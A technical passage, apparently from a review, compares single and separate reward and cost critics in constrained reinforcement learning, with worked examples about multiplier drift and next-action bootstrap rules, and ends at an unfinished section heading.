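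A single estimator could train on (r − λc)/(1 + λ), which would keep its values within a fixed range and so solve the problem of scale, but it wouldn't remove the delay after λ changes. In the car example, the rescaled scores at λ = 100 are 49/101 = 0.485 for staying in lane and 51/101 = 0.505 for overtaking. At λ = 200 they should be 48/201 = 0.239 and 46/201 = 0.229, so the car should stay in lane. If the errors again shrink by a factor of 0.99 with each backup, the car keeps overtaking for 109 backups, compared with 69 without rescaling. Changing λ now also changes the weight on the reward, so the network has to relearn the reward part too. It makes more sense to estimate the values separately and rescale after combining them.

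Separate gradients also let the agent correct for the designer's choice of reward scale. If someone multiplies all rewards by 10, the right λ becomes 10 times larger, and every setting that governs λ needs the same adjustment. Stooke and colleagues multiply the cost gradient by the ratio of the lengths of g_R and g_C, so that reward and cost always have equal influence when λ = 1. On a navigation task with rewards scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10, training differed dramatically across the scales without this correction and was almost identical with it. A critic for the weighted sum gives only the combined gradient, so the agent can't compute this ratio from it.

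### Tests of one critic against several

Many papers with separate critics report good results, but their comparisons usually test something other than the separate critics. Bohez and colleagues, for example, trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk at 0.5 metres per second or more with as little power as possible. With an automatically adjusted multiplier, the robot exceeded the target by 0.05 metres per second and had an average power penalty of 143 watts. The closest agent with a fixed penalty weight exceeded it by 0.13 metres per second and had a penalty of 251 watts. This supports adjusting the weight automatically, but it doesn't show whether a single critic for the weighted sum would have done as well.

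*Why Dedicated Critics* addresses the question directly. Its theorem covers problems with several constraints, and critics dedicated to the reward and to each constraint turn out to be free of the bias that drift gives a single, "mixed" critic. The error derived earlier for one constraint extends to several. If the multipliers change by Δλ₁, Δλ₂ and so on, a single estimator that was correct beforehand is now off by

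Δλ₁Q_C1(s, a) + Δλ₂Q_C2(s, a) + …

With several constraints, one multiplier can rise while another falls, and the resulting error can be hard to notice. Suppose a battery controller can charge or discharge. Charging has a future voltage cost of 8 and a future line-loading cost of 2, discharging has 2 and 8, and the rewards are equal. With multipliers of 1 for voltage and 2 for line loading, the weighted costs are 12 for charging and 18 for discharging, so the controller should charge. If the multipliers swap, the weighted costs swap too, and it should discharge. A single estimator still ranks charging first, because it underestimates the weighted cost of charging by 6 and overestimates that of discharging by 6. These errors cancel in the average, so a designer who watched only the average predicted value would not notice that the ranking is wrong. A compromise design with one critic for reward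 and one for the weighted sum of all the costs would have the same problem.

*Why Dedicated Critics* reports experiments on a simple example and a realistic power-system environment with several constraints. In the power system, the dedicated critics satisfied the constraints and the mixed critic did not. The abstract reports this only as success or failure, and near a limit a small difference in cost can decide which occurs. The result fits the theorem and is the most relevant experimental evidence available for constrained agents. But dedicated critics could also do better because together they can have more capacity than one mixed critic, and because each has a simpler signal to fit. Running both designs with the multipliers frozen would help separate these explanations, since it would remove drift and any remaining gap would have to come from how well the networks fit.

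*Critic Architecture Matters* (Yardımcı, 2026) comes close to that condition because its rewards have no changing multiplier. Yardımcı trained a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid robot to walk and to reach for targets with its right arm, using one actor for the legs and another for the arm. The study compared a unified critic, which estimated the combined value of the walking and reaching rewards, with a separate critic for each actor that received only that actor's reward.

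Yardımcı then tested each trained policy for 3,000 steps standing and 3,000 steps walking. A reach counted as "validated" if it got within 6 centimetres of the target, moved the hand at least 10 centimetres and finished within 150 steps.

| | Unified critic | Dual critics |
|---|---|---|
| Validated reaches, standing | 53.8% | 65.2% |
| Average time to reach, standing | 22.6 steps | 6.5 steps |
| Validated reaches per 1,000 steps, standing | 7.0 | 14.3 |
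| Validated reaches, walking | 51.1% | 63.1% |
| Average time to reach, walking | 16.4 steps | 7.0 steps |
| Average size of arm actions | 1.22 | 2.54 |

Yardımcı thinks the walking reward dominated the unified critic early in training, which led to overly cautious arm movements. The problem was not visible in the training statistics, where the policy with the unified critic had 3.3 million reaches and had advanced to level 10 of a curriculum that runs from 0 to 12. Only the standardised test showed how slow the policy was. A third policy, with dual critics and five extra mechanisms against false reaches, had a validated rate of 60.9% when standing, though it had trained for fewer iterations.

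The difference in success rates could be due to chance. The published rates imply 43 validated reaches in 66 attempts for the dual critics and 21 in 39 for the unified one. With samples this small, the difference of 11 percentage points is only slightly larger than its standard error. The difference in speed is much larger, but each design was trained only once, which Yardımcı lists among the study's limitations.

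The two versions also differed in their arm actors, which had 12 outputs, including the fingers, with the unified critic and 5 with the dual critics. Yardımcı argues that the critic is still the most likely explanation because the 5 joints are a subset of the 12. But an actor with fewer joints to control has less to explore and may learn to reach faster for that reason alone.

Even a clean version of this result would transfer only partly to constrained agents. The dual design never adds the two values together. The arm learns from the reaching reward alone, so fluctuations in the walking reward don't disturb its updates. A constrained car has one actor, which must respond to both reward and cost through Q_R − λQ_C. If the humanoid's critics were exact and each actor received their sum, the identity would make the two designs equivalent. The gain may therefore come from keeping the actors'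 signals separate, which a constrained agent can't do. *Multi-Critic Learning for Whole-Body End-Effector Twist Tracking* (Vijayan, 2025) splits the critics in a similar way for a four-legged robot with an arm and tests the controller on real hardware. It reports simpler reward tuning and better resolution of conflicts between the tasks, but like the humanoid study, it has no changing multiplier.

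### The price of separation

The most obvious drawback of separate estimators is the number of networks. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* trains game characters under five constraints, plus a sixth for reaching the goal, so it needs seven critics, one for the reward and one for each constraint. SAC trains two copies of each critic, which makes 14 networks, not counting target networks. In the smaller test environment, each network has two hidden layers of 256 units and about 81,000 weights, so the critics have about 1.1 million weights in total, compared with 160,000 for one pair. That is small by current standards, but the extra networks would matter more if they were large and processed camera images.

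The objection from Girstl and colleagues, that separate estimators each relearn the same dynamics, applies to all seven critics here, because each must learn where a jump will land the character before it can predict anything useful. The battery controller in *Physics-Informed Graph-Based Safe RL with Constraint-Specific Critics for Community Battery Coordination* avoids much of this repetition with a shared encoder and a small output network for each critic. Bohez and colleagues also share layers, and their network outputs the multiplier as well. They had to choose how heavily to weight the multiplier's training error relative to the value errors, and their choice ranged from 1 to 0.0001 depending on the task.

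Separation also changes whether estimation errors cancel. If the reward estimate is off by ε_R and the cost estimate by ε_C, the combined score is off by ε_R − λε_C. At λ = 100, an error of 0.02 in the cost value of overtaking shifts the score by 2 points, the car's entire margin for preferring to overtake. A single estimator needs the same precision on crashes, because a crash counts for −100 in its training signal.

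Suppose every step has a reward of 1 and a cost of 0.01, and λ is 100. The penalised reward is then zero at every step, so a single estimator only has to learn the value 0, which is easy. Separate estimators have to learn Q_R = 100 and Q_C = 1, and the agent then subtracts 100 × 1 from 100. If the estimate of Q_R is 2% too high and the estimate of Q_C is 2% too low, the result is 102 − 98 = 4 instead of 0. If both are 2% too high, perhaps because both networks overestimate how long trips last, the errors cancel. Networks that train independently are less likely to make the same mistake, so their errors may not cancel.

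More constraints give more chances for a bad estimate. *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* (2023) warns that the likelihood of a wrong policy gradient "grows exponentially" with multiple constraints. If each critic independently has a 5% chance of an error large enough to matter, the chance that at least one has such an error is 26% with six critics and 40% with ten. The paper's wording is therefore loose, because strictly the chance that all the critics are right shrinks exponentially. One bad critic may also do no harm. A constraint that the agent easily meets has a multiplier near zero, so errors in its cost value hardly affect the score.

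## Which next action should each estimator assume?

Every bootstrap target needs a next action a′. With a single estimator the choice is easy, because Q-learning has one list of values and takes the highest. Separate estimators produce two lists, and the action with the highest reward value often isn't the one with the lowest cost value. Published algorithms pick a′ in four main ways:

- The own-best rule uses a different action in each target: the one with the highest Q_R for reward and the one with the lowest Q_C for cost.
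- The shared rule uses the action with the highest combined score, Q_R − λQ_C, in both targets.
- The filtered rule discards actions whose cost value exceeds a limit, then uses the remaining action with the highest Q_R in both targets.
- The policy-network rule samples a′ from the actor.

Suppose a car can drive to a junction or take a bypass. The bypass brings a reward of 6 and no cost. At the junction, the car can cross fast, for a reward of 10 and a cost of 1, or slowly, for no reward and no cost. Without discounting, crossing fast is worth 10 − λ and crossing slowly is worth 0, so the junction is worth max(10 − λ, 0). The bypass is worth 6 whatever λ is, so it is the better route when λ is above 4.

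At λ = 5 the junction's true value is 5, and the four rules value it as follows.

| Rule | a′ in the reward target | a′ in the cost target | Q_R | Q_C | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own-best | fast | slow | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Shared | fast | fast | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| Filtered, cost limit 0.1 | slow | slow | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy network that crosses fast half the time | either | either | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

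Only the own-best rule scores the junction higher than the bypass. It combines the reward of crossing fast with the safety of crossing slowly, though no driver could get both in one crossing.

### Why the own-best rule overestimates

The error always has the same sign. For any action a′ in the next state, the highest Q_R is at least Q_R(s′, a′) and the lowest Q_C is at most Q_C(s′, a′). Since λ is never negative,

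max Q_R(s′, ·) − λ min Q_C(s′, ·) ≥ max over a′ of [Q_R(s′, a′) − λQ_C(s′, a′)].

When λ is above zero, the two sides are equal only if the same action has both the highest reward value and the lowest cost value.

Over many steps, own-best training moves Q_R(s, a) towards the highest reward, and Q_C(s, a) towards the lowest cost, that any policy could get after a. The combined score is therefore an upper bound on the penalised value of every policy, and perhaps no policy reaches it. For the junction, the bound is 10 − λ × 0 = 10, however large λ becomes.

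Raising the multiplier λ doesn't correct the mistake. The car always drives to the junction. There it compares fast and slow correctly, because no further action follows either one, so it crosses fast if λ is below 10 and slowly if λ is above 10. With a cost budget of 0.1, λ would hover around 10. If the car then crosses fast on 10% of trips, it earns an average reward of 1. Taking the bypass on the other 90% would raise the average to 6.4 at the same cost.

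The overestimate can also stop an agent from doing anything. Suppose the car can cross fast, take the bypass or wait where it is for one step, with γ = 0.99. The own-best reward value of waiting is 0.99 × 10 = 9.9, because the car could still cross fast afterwards. The cost value is 0, because it could still take the bypass. Waiting therefore scores 9.9, compared with 10 − λ for crossing fast and 6 for the bypass. If λ is above 0.1, the car waits, then faces the same choice at the next step and waits again.

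*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) calls such a state an attractor. The paper studies agents that add up several reward estimators, but the same mathematics applies to costs, since a cost is a reward with a negative weight. In its basic example, there are two goals, and reaching either one ends the episode. If the goals are equally valuable, an own-best agent prefers to stay put whenever γ is above 0.5. Adding randomness to the policy doesn't help, because staying put isn't tied with the other actions.

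Laroche and colleagues also observed this in a maze game, where a character earns 1 point for each fruit it collects and loses 10 when a ghost touches it. They trained an estimator for each possible fruit. With the own-best rule and γ = 0.9, the character went to the middle of the maze and stood still until a ghost came close. With γ = 0.4, it played almost perfectly, because distant fruit then had little value and going for the nearest one was nearly the best plan. The shared rule also played almost perfectly, but with γ = 0.9. With noisy rewards, the shared rule outperformed the own-best rule even when the shared rule's noise had 100 times the variance, because an agent with a low discount factor can't detect distant fruit through the noise.

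*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, by Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, uses the separate estimates to show where an own-best agent goes wrong. In one grid world, an agent stood directly below a treasure worth 15 points and repeatedly walked into a wall until the episode ended. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode. The treasure estimator assumed that the agent could still collect the treasure after bumping into the wall, and the gold estimator assumed that it could still collect some gold elsewhere, so the sum counted both. On a task of landing a spacecraft, the own-best agent got steadily worse and preferred crashing to using fuel, while agents whose estimators all assumed the same next action learned to land.

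### From Q-decomposition to a shared rule

The problem predates deep reinforcement learning. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) describes an agent built from simpler subagents, each with its own reward function and learning process. At every step, the subagents report a Q-value for each action, and a central arbitrator takes the action whose Q-values have the highest sum. A constrained agent with separate estimators has the same structure, with one subagent for reward and one for −λ times cost.

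Russell and Zimdars found that if each subagent runs Q-learning on its own reward, the agent's overall behaviour is suboptimal, because each subagent's values assume that it will choose every action from the next step on. Running Sarsa in each subagent instead makes the overall policy optimal, because a Sarsa target uses the action that the agent takes next. The arbitrator chooses that action, so all the subagents estimate values for the same future behaviour.

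Sarsa's own drawback is that its values include the effects of the agent's random exploratory moves, as the cliff example showed. Juozapaitis and colleagues note that it therefore converges only to a nearly optimal policy if exploration never stops, and that its values don't describe the agent once exploration is switched off. A replay buffer adds another problem because its stored next actions come from older policies. Juozapaitis and colleagues avoid this in their deep version of Sarsa by sampling the next action from the current policy.

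The shared rule avoids both problems by using the arbitrator's best action, whatever the agent did at the time. Call that action a*. Subtracting λ times the cost target from the reward target gives

r − λc + γ[Q_R(s′, a*) − λQ_C(s′, a*)].

Because a* has the highest combined score, the bracket equals the maximum of Q_R − λQ_C over all next actions. This gives the Q-learning target for the penalised reward. If the values are stored in a table and λ is fixed, the combined score therefore converges to its best achievable value under the usual conditions for Q-learning. Laroche and colleagues prove optimality by the same argument, provided that every estimator receives the full state. Their fruit estimators received only the positions of the character and one fruit, so the theorem didn't cover the maze experiment, although the rule worked well there.

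Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that Q_R and Q_C each converge to their own value under the optimal policy. This doesn't follow immediately from the convergence of the combined score, because a* keeps changing early in training, and an update to one estimator then doesn't necessarily bring it closer to a fixed value. Their proof shows that this problem disappears after a finite number of updates.

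When two actions tie, a state's combined score is the same whichever is chosen, but its separate reward and cost values depend on how the algorithm breaks the tie. At the junction with λ = 10, crossing fast and crossing slowly both have a combined score of 0, but one has Q_R = 10 and Q_C = 1 while the other has 0 for both. Such ties are not rare in constrained problems, because the best multiplier is often one at which two policies tie.

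Soon after Q-decomposition, Geibel and Wysotzki (2005) used a shared rule in a constrained agent. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, they learned one table for reward and one for the risk of entering an error state. They weighted reward instead of cost, so their score is ξQ_R − Q_C, where ξ corresponds to 1/λ. Both tables bootstrap from the action with the highest score, and ties go to the action with more reward. The agent starts with ξ = 0, which gives the safest policy it can find. It then raises ξ in small steps, relearning after each one, until the risk in some state exceeds the limit.

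For a fixed ξ, Geibel and Wysotzki guarantee convergence to an optimal policy only if reward and cost have the same discount factor. With different factors, γ no longer comes out in front of the bracket in the derivation above, so the combined score has no recursive equation of its own. They warn that learning may then oscillate. In a test on a 6 × 6 grid, with a factor of 0.9 for reward and 1 for risk, the algorithm still settled on an acceptable policy, which they attribute to a learning rate that shrinks towards zero. A version with equal factors found the same policy. With a shared rule, giving cost its own discount factor therefore risks oscillation, though a test on one small grid can't show how often it occurs.

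### Greedy invariance

In *Risk-Aware Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, a master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology, Cheng (2026) shows what estimators gain from sharing the next action. Suppose a deterministic rule assigns a next action to every state, and the reward estimator, the cost estimator and a single estimator of r − λc all learn with that rule. Then, for any fixed λ ≥ 0, acting greedily on Q_R − λQ_C gives the same actions as acting greedily on the single estimator's values, which Cheng calls greedy invariance. The proof applies the linearity identity from the previous section to the one future that the rule generates.

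If the reward and cost estimators assume different next actions, their values are averages over different futures. The weighted difference between those values may not be the value of any policy, as with the junction's score of 10.

In the thesis, Cheng wants to limit the average cost of the worst few per cent of episodes, but the identity doesn't apply directly to that average. Cheng fixes a threshold for a bad episode and weights each step's cost by the estimated probability that the episode's total cost will end above it. For a given policy and threshold, these weighted costs add up like ordinary ones, so the identity applies to them.

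Cheng makes clear that the proposition is narrow. It shows that two ways of storing the values are equivalent for one λ and one fixed rule. It doesn't show that the rule chooses good actions, which requires the Q-learning argument above, or that anything converges while λ is changing. Under the shared rule, λ also helps determine which action is a*, so the targets can change when λ does. The own-best rule avoids this problem because its targets never involve λ, but its values for the junction are equally wrong at λ = 5 and λ = 100.

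### Filtering out costly actions

Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, do without a multiplier. Their agent, Constrained DQN, treats an action as acceptable in a state if its estimated cost is at or below a fixed limit. The reward target is

r + γ × (the highest Q_R among the acceptable actions in the next state),

and the cost target uses the same action. The cost estimate covers only the next few steps and has no discounting, so a designer can write a rule such as "at most two lane changes in 10 seconds" directly. The algorithm learns it in stages: the one-step estimate is trained on the observed cost, the two-step estimate on the observed cost plus the next state's one-step estimate, and so on.

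A simpler method ignores costs in the reward target and removes unacceptable actions only when the agent acts, but it can lead the agent to choose the worse of two safe routes. Kalweit and colleagues show this with a small example. One route has a return of 3 but passes through an unsafe state, and a safe branch off that route has a return of 1. A separate safe route has a return of 2. An agent that filters only when it acts starts on the first route because it expects 3, but the unsafe action is blocked, so it takes the branch and gets 1. If the targets also exclude the unsafe action, the agent learns that the first route is worth only 1 and takes the one worth 2. This error is related to the own-best error, because the reward values are based on later actions that the agent won't be allowed to take.

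The filtered rule handles the junction correctly. With a cost limit of 0.1, it excludes crossing fast, values the junction at 0 and takes the bypass, earning a reward of 6. The best policy with an average cost of 0.1 earns 6.4 by sometimes crossing fast. The filtered rule can't do this because it limits the expected cost of each action separately and always picks the same action in a given state. This makes it stricter than the constraint in a CMDP, and that strictness may be welcome in many applications.

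Its main weakness is that whether an action is acceptable depends on what the agent does later. Suppose the limit is two lane changes in 10 seconds, the agent makes a decision every 2 seconds, and the current policy never changes lane. A lane change now gives an expected total of 1, so it is acceptable in every state. If changing lanes always has the higher reward estimate, the next policy changes lane at every step, which makes five changes in 10 seconds. Under that policy, even staying in lane now leads to four changes, so no action is acceptable. Kalweit and colleagues prove that a policy-iteration version of their method converges to the best deterministic policy, but the proof counts an action as acceptable only if it leads to no violations. It doesn't cover this example, which can't arise when costs are non-negative and the limit is zero.

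Constrained DQN was tested on lane changes in simulated highway traffic, with constraints on safety, keeping right and the number of lane changes. All the agents learned from the same 500,000 transitions, collected by a random policy. Averaged over ten training runs, Constrained DQN was the only agent that met every constraint at every time step, and it also drove close to the desired speed. The agent that filtered actions only when acting, not when learning, stayed in its starting lane in every run. Agents with weighted penalties either drove fast and broke many constraints or drove slowly and broke few.

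Kalweit and colleagues chose fixed weights for those penalties by trying 50 random settings. They describe one of these baselines as Lagrangian, but it had no multiplier that adjusted during training and no separate cost estimator to combine with the reward. The experiment therefore supports filtering in the targets over filtering at action time, but it did not compare the filtered rule with a shared rule based on Q_R − λQ_C. They also trained an agent on about 20,000 transitions recorded from human drivers on German highways. In simulated traffic of 20 to 40 vehicles, this agent did as well as the one trained in simulation, but their performance differed somewhat in denser traffic.

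Driving research still cites the method. *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options* (2025) lists it among the extensions of deep Q-learning, as a way to handle action sets that vary with the state.

### Sampling the next action from the policy

An actor–critic agent with continuous actions can't easily search for the action with the highest Q_R or the lowest Q_C, so the own-best rule would need two extra actors, one trained only for reward and one only for safety. Giving both critics the action that the existing actor outputs for the next state is simpler.

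It is standard practice for both estimators to assume that the same policy chooses the next action. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of building temperature control, adds a cost critic and a multiplier update to two off-policy algorithms, SAC and DDPG, to make constrained versions of them. DDPG's actor outputs a single action for each state. *Constrained Flow Policy Updates* (2026) defines the reward and cost values of an action by what follows it "under the current policy", and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also defines both critics for the same policy.

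Because both critics describe the same policy, the linearity identity holds throughout training, even when the policy is poor. Perfect estimates can't exceed what the best policy could achieve, because they are the values of an actual policy, but they may be lower. If the actor crosses the junction fast half the time, the score at λ = 5 is 2.5, although a better actor could get 5. If the actor then learns to cross fast every time and λ rises to 12, the score is −2, although crossing slowly would give 0. In both cases, the values improve only after the actor does.

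The critics can use different samples of the next action, as long as both come from the same policy, but sharing one sample can reduce noise considerably. Suppose λ = 10 and the actor crosses fast half the time. With a shared sample, the next-state score is always 0: 10 − 10 after crossing fast and 0 − 0 after crossing slowly. With independent samples, the score can be 10, 0 or −10, which still averages 0 but has a standard deviation of about 7.

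### SafeDQN: an own-best algorithm that worked

Schmidt and colleagues chose the own-best rule for SafeDQN, and most of their results were good. Its two networks train on the same batches, and their eight-step targets bootstrap from the highest Q_R for reward and the lowest Q_C for cost. The car takes the action with the highest Q_R − λQ_C, apart from random exploration, which falls to 5% of its actions. (The paper prints the combined score as Q_R + λQ_C. A crash has a positive cost, so a plus sign would make the car seek out crashes. The minus sign agrees with the penalised reward that the paper gives earlier.)

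The tests covered three city and three highway scenarios in the SUMO traffic simulator. To make the traffic erratic, Schmidt and colleagues gave other vehicles random preferred speeds and made a random vehicle ahead of the car brake hard every three seconds. The baselines were deep Q-learning and PPO, both with a fixed penalty for crashing, and RCPO+, a version of PPO with an adjustable multiplier and separate critics. The tests also included SafeDQN-AltObjective, a variant of SafeDQN in which both targets use the action with the best combined score. Each algorithm ran four times on each scenario.

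The table gives the average return and, after the slash, the percentage of trips that ended in a crash.

| Scenario | Deep Q-learning | PPO | RCPO+ | SafeDQN (own-best) | SafeDQN-AltObjective (shared) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | 78 / 0 | 141 / 8 | 149 / 4 | 150 / 0 | 158 / 0 |
| Right turn | 74 / 30 | 111 / 10 | 71 / 4 | 156 / 0 | 151 / 0 |
| Roundabout | 42 / 4 | 118 / 18 | 66 / 6 | 44 / 0 | 97 / 0 |
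| Highway: drive | 14 / 20 | 144 / 20 | 153 / 16 | 107 / 18 | 96 / 38 |
| Highway: merge | 4 / 0 | 45 / 2 | 21 / 0 | 5 / 0 | 4 / 0 |
| Highway: split | 40 / 0 | 148 / 6 | 66 / 0 | 132 / 0 | 88 / 1 |

SafeDQN had no crashes on five of the six scenarios. It matched or exceeded every baseline's return on the two turns, but earned little on the roundabout and on merging. On the straight highway it crashed on 18% of trips. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that random driving does fairly well there, which favours PPO's randomised policies over Q-learning's deterministic ones.

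These are best-case figures. For each run, the authors took roughly the tenth of test points with the lowest crash rates and reported the one with the highest return. Even without that selection, no crashes in 400 trips (four runs of 100) would be compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 0.7%, seven times SafeDQN's limit of 0.1%. The comparison with RCPO+ isn't quite even, because its limit was 1%. But RCPO+ exceeded that limit on four scenarios, so the looser setting doesn't fully explain its crashes.

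The agents in the last two columns differ only in how they choose a′, so comparing them shows the effect of the next-action rule. Schmidt and colleagues expected the shared rule to reduce overestimation where the action with the most reward is too risky to take, which is the junction problem, but they call the results mixed. The shared rule raised the return on the roundabout from 44 to 97, but it also raised the crash rate on the straight highway from 18% to 38%. Both differences are about three times their standard errors, if the published spreads are standard deviations over the four runs. Most of the other differences are well within the noise. Schmidt and colleagues also noticed that SafeDQN sometimes oscillated during training and that the shared rule made this less noticeable.

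They kept the own-best rule because it was easier to implement and because more complicated objectives, such as Constrained DQN's, "did not improve performance or safety". In theory, the own-best rule can fail badly, and it sometimes does in the maze, treasure and spacecraft experiments. Several features of the driving experiments probably made the flaw less harmful there.

A crash brought a reward of −100 as well as a cost of 1. If crossing the junction fast earns 10 and causes a crash with probability p, its expected reward is 10 − 100p, which is below the 0 for crossing slowly once p exceeds 10%. Above that probability, crossing slowly has both the highest Q_R and the lowest Q_C, so the own-best rule makes no mistake. Conflicts remain at crash probabilities below 10%, a range that extends far above the limit of 0.1%.

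The eight-step targets also help because their first eight rewards and costs come from the same recorded trip, so they are consistent with each other whatever the bootstrap rule. If the car reaches the junction one step after choosing its route and half the stored trips crossed fast, the targets average Q_R = 5 and Q_C = 0.5. At λ = 5 the junction then scores 2.5, and the car correctly takes the bypass. The own-best rule applies only where the target bootstraps, eight steps later. The drawback is that the recorded steps reflect how the car drove in the past, not how it drives now.

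The flaw also does no harm when it raises every score equally. If the bypass led to the same fast-or-slow choice later on, both routes' scores would be too high by the same amount and their order wouldn't change. In traffic, most actions lead to much the same situations a few seconds later, so much of the overestimate may cancel, except when a decision commits the car to one road or another.

Schmidt and colleagues tested their cost estimates, but the test provides little evidence about the next-action rule. They labelled an action as dangerous if its Q_C was above a threshold, then checked whether a crash followed immediately. The estimators flagged between 81% and 96% of the actions that caused crashes. In five scenarios, at least 88% of the flagged actions led immediately to a crash, but on the straight highway only 21% did. A crash ends the trip, so the cost target for the action that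 causes it is 1 and doesn't depend on a next action. An own-best estimator can therefore do very well on this test and still underestimate the risk of a crash twenty steps later.

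## What error remains when the multiplier changes?

Under both the shared rule and the policy-network rule, Q_R and Q_C are based on the same future behaviour, but that behaviour suits one value of the multiplier λ. When λ changes, the agent immediately weighs Q_C by the new value, while Q_R and Q_C are still based on what it would have done under the old one. Both targets move wherever the new λ changes the preferred next action, and using separate estimators doesn't remove this part of the target drift.

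At the junction, the car can cross fast for a reward of 10 and a cost of 1, or cross slowly with no reward or cost. The bypass is worth 6. Suppose the estimators have converged at λ = 20. The car crosses slowly at this λ, so driving to the junction has Q_R = 0 and Q_C = 0. If λ falls to 2, crossing fast becomes worthwhile and the junction's true value is 10 − 2 = 8. The combined score is still 0 − 2 × 0 = 0, so the car wrongly takes the bypass until it relearns the values.

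Suppose the estimators have converged at λ = 2, with reward and cost estimates of (10, 1) for the junction, and λ then rises to 20. The junction's combined score drops to −10, but its true value is 0 because the car could now cross slowly. The bypass has a higher value than either, so the car still chooses correctly despite the error in the junction's estimate.

A single estimator makes different mistakes:

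| Change in λ | True value of the junction | Score from separate estimators | Value from a single estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 to 20 | 0 | −10 | 8 |

After the multiplier rises, the single estimator still values the junction above the bypass, while the separate estimators do not. When it falls instead, both designs have the same error. Separating the estimators removes only the direct error Δλ·Q_C, which is zero for a policy that never incurs cost.

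### The old values as a lower bound

If the stored values are exact, combining them with a new multiplier λ′ never overestimates the best value at λ′. By the linearity identity, Q_R − λ′Q_C is what the old policy would earn at λ′. The agent could still follow the old policy, so the best value is at least this high. Both errors at the junction are underestimates, which is consistent with this bound.

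The size of the error also has a limit. Let the labels "old" and "new" mark the values of the best policies at λ and at λ′. At λ the old policy was at least as good as the new one:

Q_R^new − λQ_C^new ≤ Q_R^old − λQ_C^old.

Rearranging this and inserting it into the gap at λ′ gives

best value at λ′ − stored score ≤ (λ′ − λ)(Q_C^old − Q_C^new).

A single estimator's direct error is the change in λ times the whole cost value. With separate estimators, the error is at most the change in λ times the difference in cost between the old and new behaviour. In the steady-cost example, where every step costs 0.1 whatever the agent does, that difference is zero, so separate estimators make no error. At the junction, the limit is 18 × 1 = 18 in both directions, and the actual errors were 8 and 10.

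If λ only moves slightly around the value at which two behaviours tie, the combined score stays nearly right. Crossing fast and crossing slowly score the same at λ = 10, so a multiplier that moves between 9 and 11 keeps changing the car's behaviour, but the score is never off by more than 1. The separate values still have to change by the full difference between (0, 0) and (10, 1). If the reward network has moved 60% of the way from (0, 0) to (10, 1) and the cost network 40%, the pair is (6, 0.4), which scores 2 at λ = 10, although both ways of crossing are worth 0. The score can therefore rise above what any policy could achieve while the networks relearn.

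Bellman's policy improvement theorem says that if an agent knows the exact values of a policy and always picks the action with the highest value, its new policy is at least as good as the old one from every state. Applied to the old pair at λ′, the theorem guarantees that the car's first response to the new multiplier earns at least as much penalised reward at λ′ as carrying on as before. When the multiplier falls to 2, the car keeps taking the bypass and still earns 6, although it could have earned 8. When the multiplier rises to 20, the car improves from −10 to 6.

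A policy that is "no worse" can still be far from good. If a shortcut with a reward of 5 and a cost of 0.6 replaces the bypass, then at λ = 2 the junction scores 8 and the shortcut 3.8, so the car chooses the junction. At λ = 20, the junction scores −10 and the shortcut −7, so the car takes the shortcut at a cost of 0.6, although it could have driven to the junction and crossed slowly at no cost.

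Neural networks never estimate the values exactly. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) proves that if every estimate is within ε of the truth, acting greedily can make the agent worse by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). For a combined score, ε can be as large as the reward error plus λ′ times the cost error. With errors of 0.5 in reward and 0.01 in cost, ε is 1.5 at λ = 100 and 2.5 at λ = 200, so raising λ weakens the guarantee even if neither network changes. At γ = 0.99, the guarantee allows losses of up to 300 and 500. The car's total reward can't exceed 100, so the guarantee isn't useful here, though typical losses may be far smaller than the worst case. The lower bound weakens less, since the score can exceed the best value by at most ε. Both results also assume one well-defined old policy, and when λ changes every few thousand steps,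 the networks may hold a blend of values from several policies.

An agent can tighten the lower bound by keeping more than one old pair. Each pair's score is a lower bound, so the highest score is too. For the junction, the pairs (0, 0) and (10, 1) together give max(0, 10 − λ), which is exact for every λ. Barreto and colleagues prove that acting on the highest of several policies' values is at least as good as following any one of them, with the same allowance for error. They tested this in a navigation task where the rewards for three classes of object changed every 20,000 transitions, for 250 tasks in a row. Their agent's average return was more than double that of an earlier method for reusing old policies, which roughly doubled the return of plain Q-learning. The rewards in these tasks jumped at random, and the agent had no cost budget. *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor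 Features* (2022) applies the same idea to reward values combined with λ-weighted constraint values, to carry policies over to new tasks. This approach might suit an oscillating λ, which keeps returning to multipliers the agent has already learned, but every saved pair adds two networks.

### How long the error lasts

At the junction, one backup is enough to correct the error. No action follows the crossing, so the networks already have the right values for crossing fast, and the next target for driving to the junction will use them.

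If the road to the junction is 20 steps long and the car chooses between road and bypass at its start, every step of the road still has the pair (0, 0) after λ falls from 20 to 2. Each backup corrects one step, beginning with the last, so the car changes its choice only after the twentieth backup. Until then, the road's score at the start stays at 0. If the agent uses one-step targets and freezes its target network for 10,000 steps at a time, as in the driving experiments, 20 backups take 200,000 steps. Schmidt and colleagues' schedule would change λ 100 times in that period, and λ could be back above 10 before the car had learned to use the junction.

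A single estimator would need 21 backups, one more than the separate pair, because it would first have to relearn the value of crossing fast. If the multiplier rose from 2 to 20, the single estimator would keep sending the car down the road until the twenty-first backup. Separate estimators would send the car to the bypass at once, though their score for the road would stay too low for 20 backups.

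Targets that add up several observed steps spread the correction across more steps in each round, but they can slow it down near the junction. The car crossed slowly while λ was 20, so the recorded signals in those targets come from slow crossings, and the estimates for the states closest to the junction can't be corrected until the car makes new trips.

An on-policy agent that always takes the bypass can get stuck doing so, because it collects no data at the junction. Its actor never learns to cross fast there, and its critics never learn to estimate the benefit. Only exploration can break this pattern. An agent with a replay buffer can at least learn from old visits.

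### Changing the multiplier more slowly

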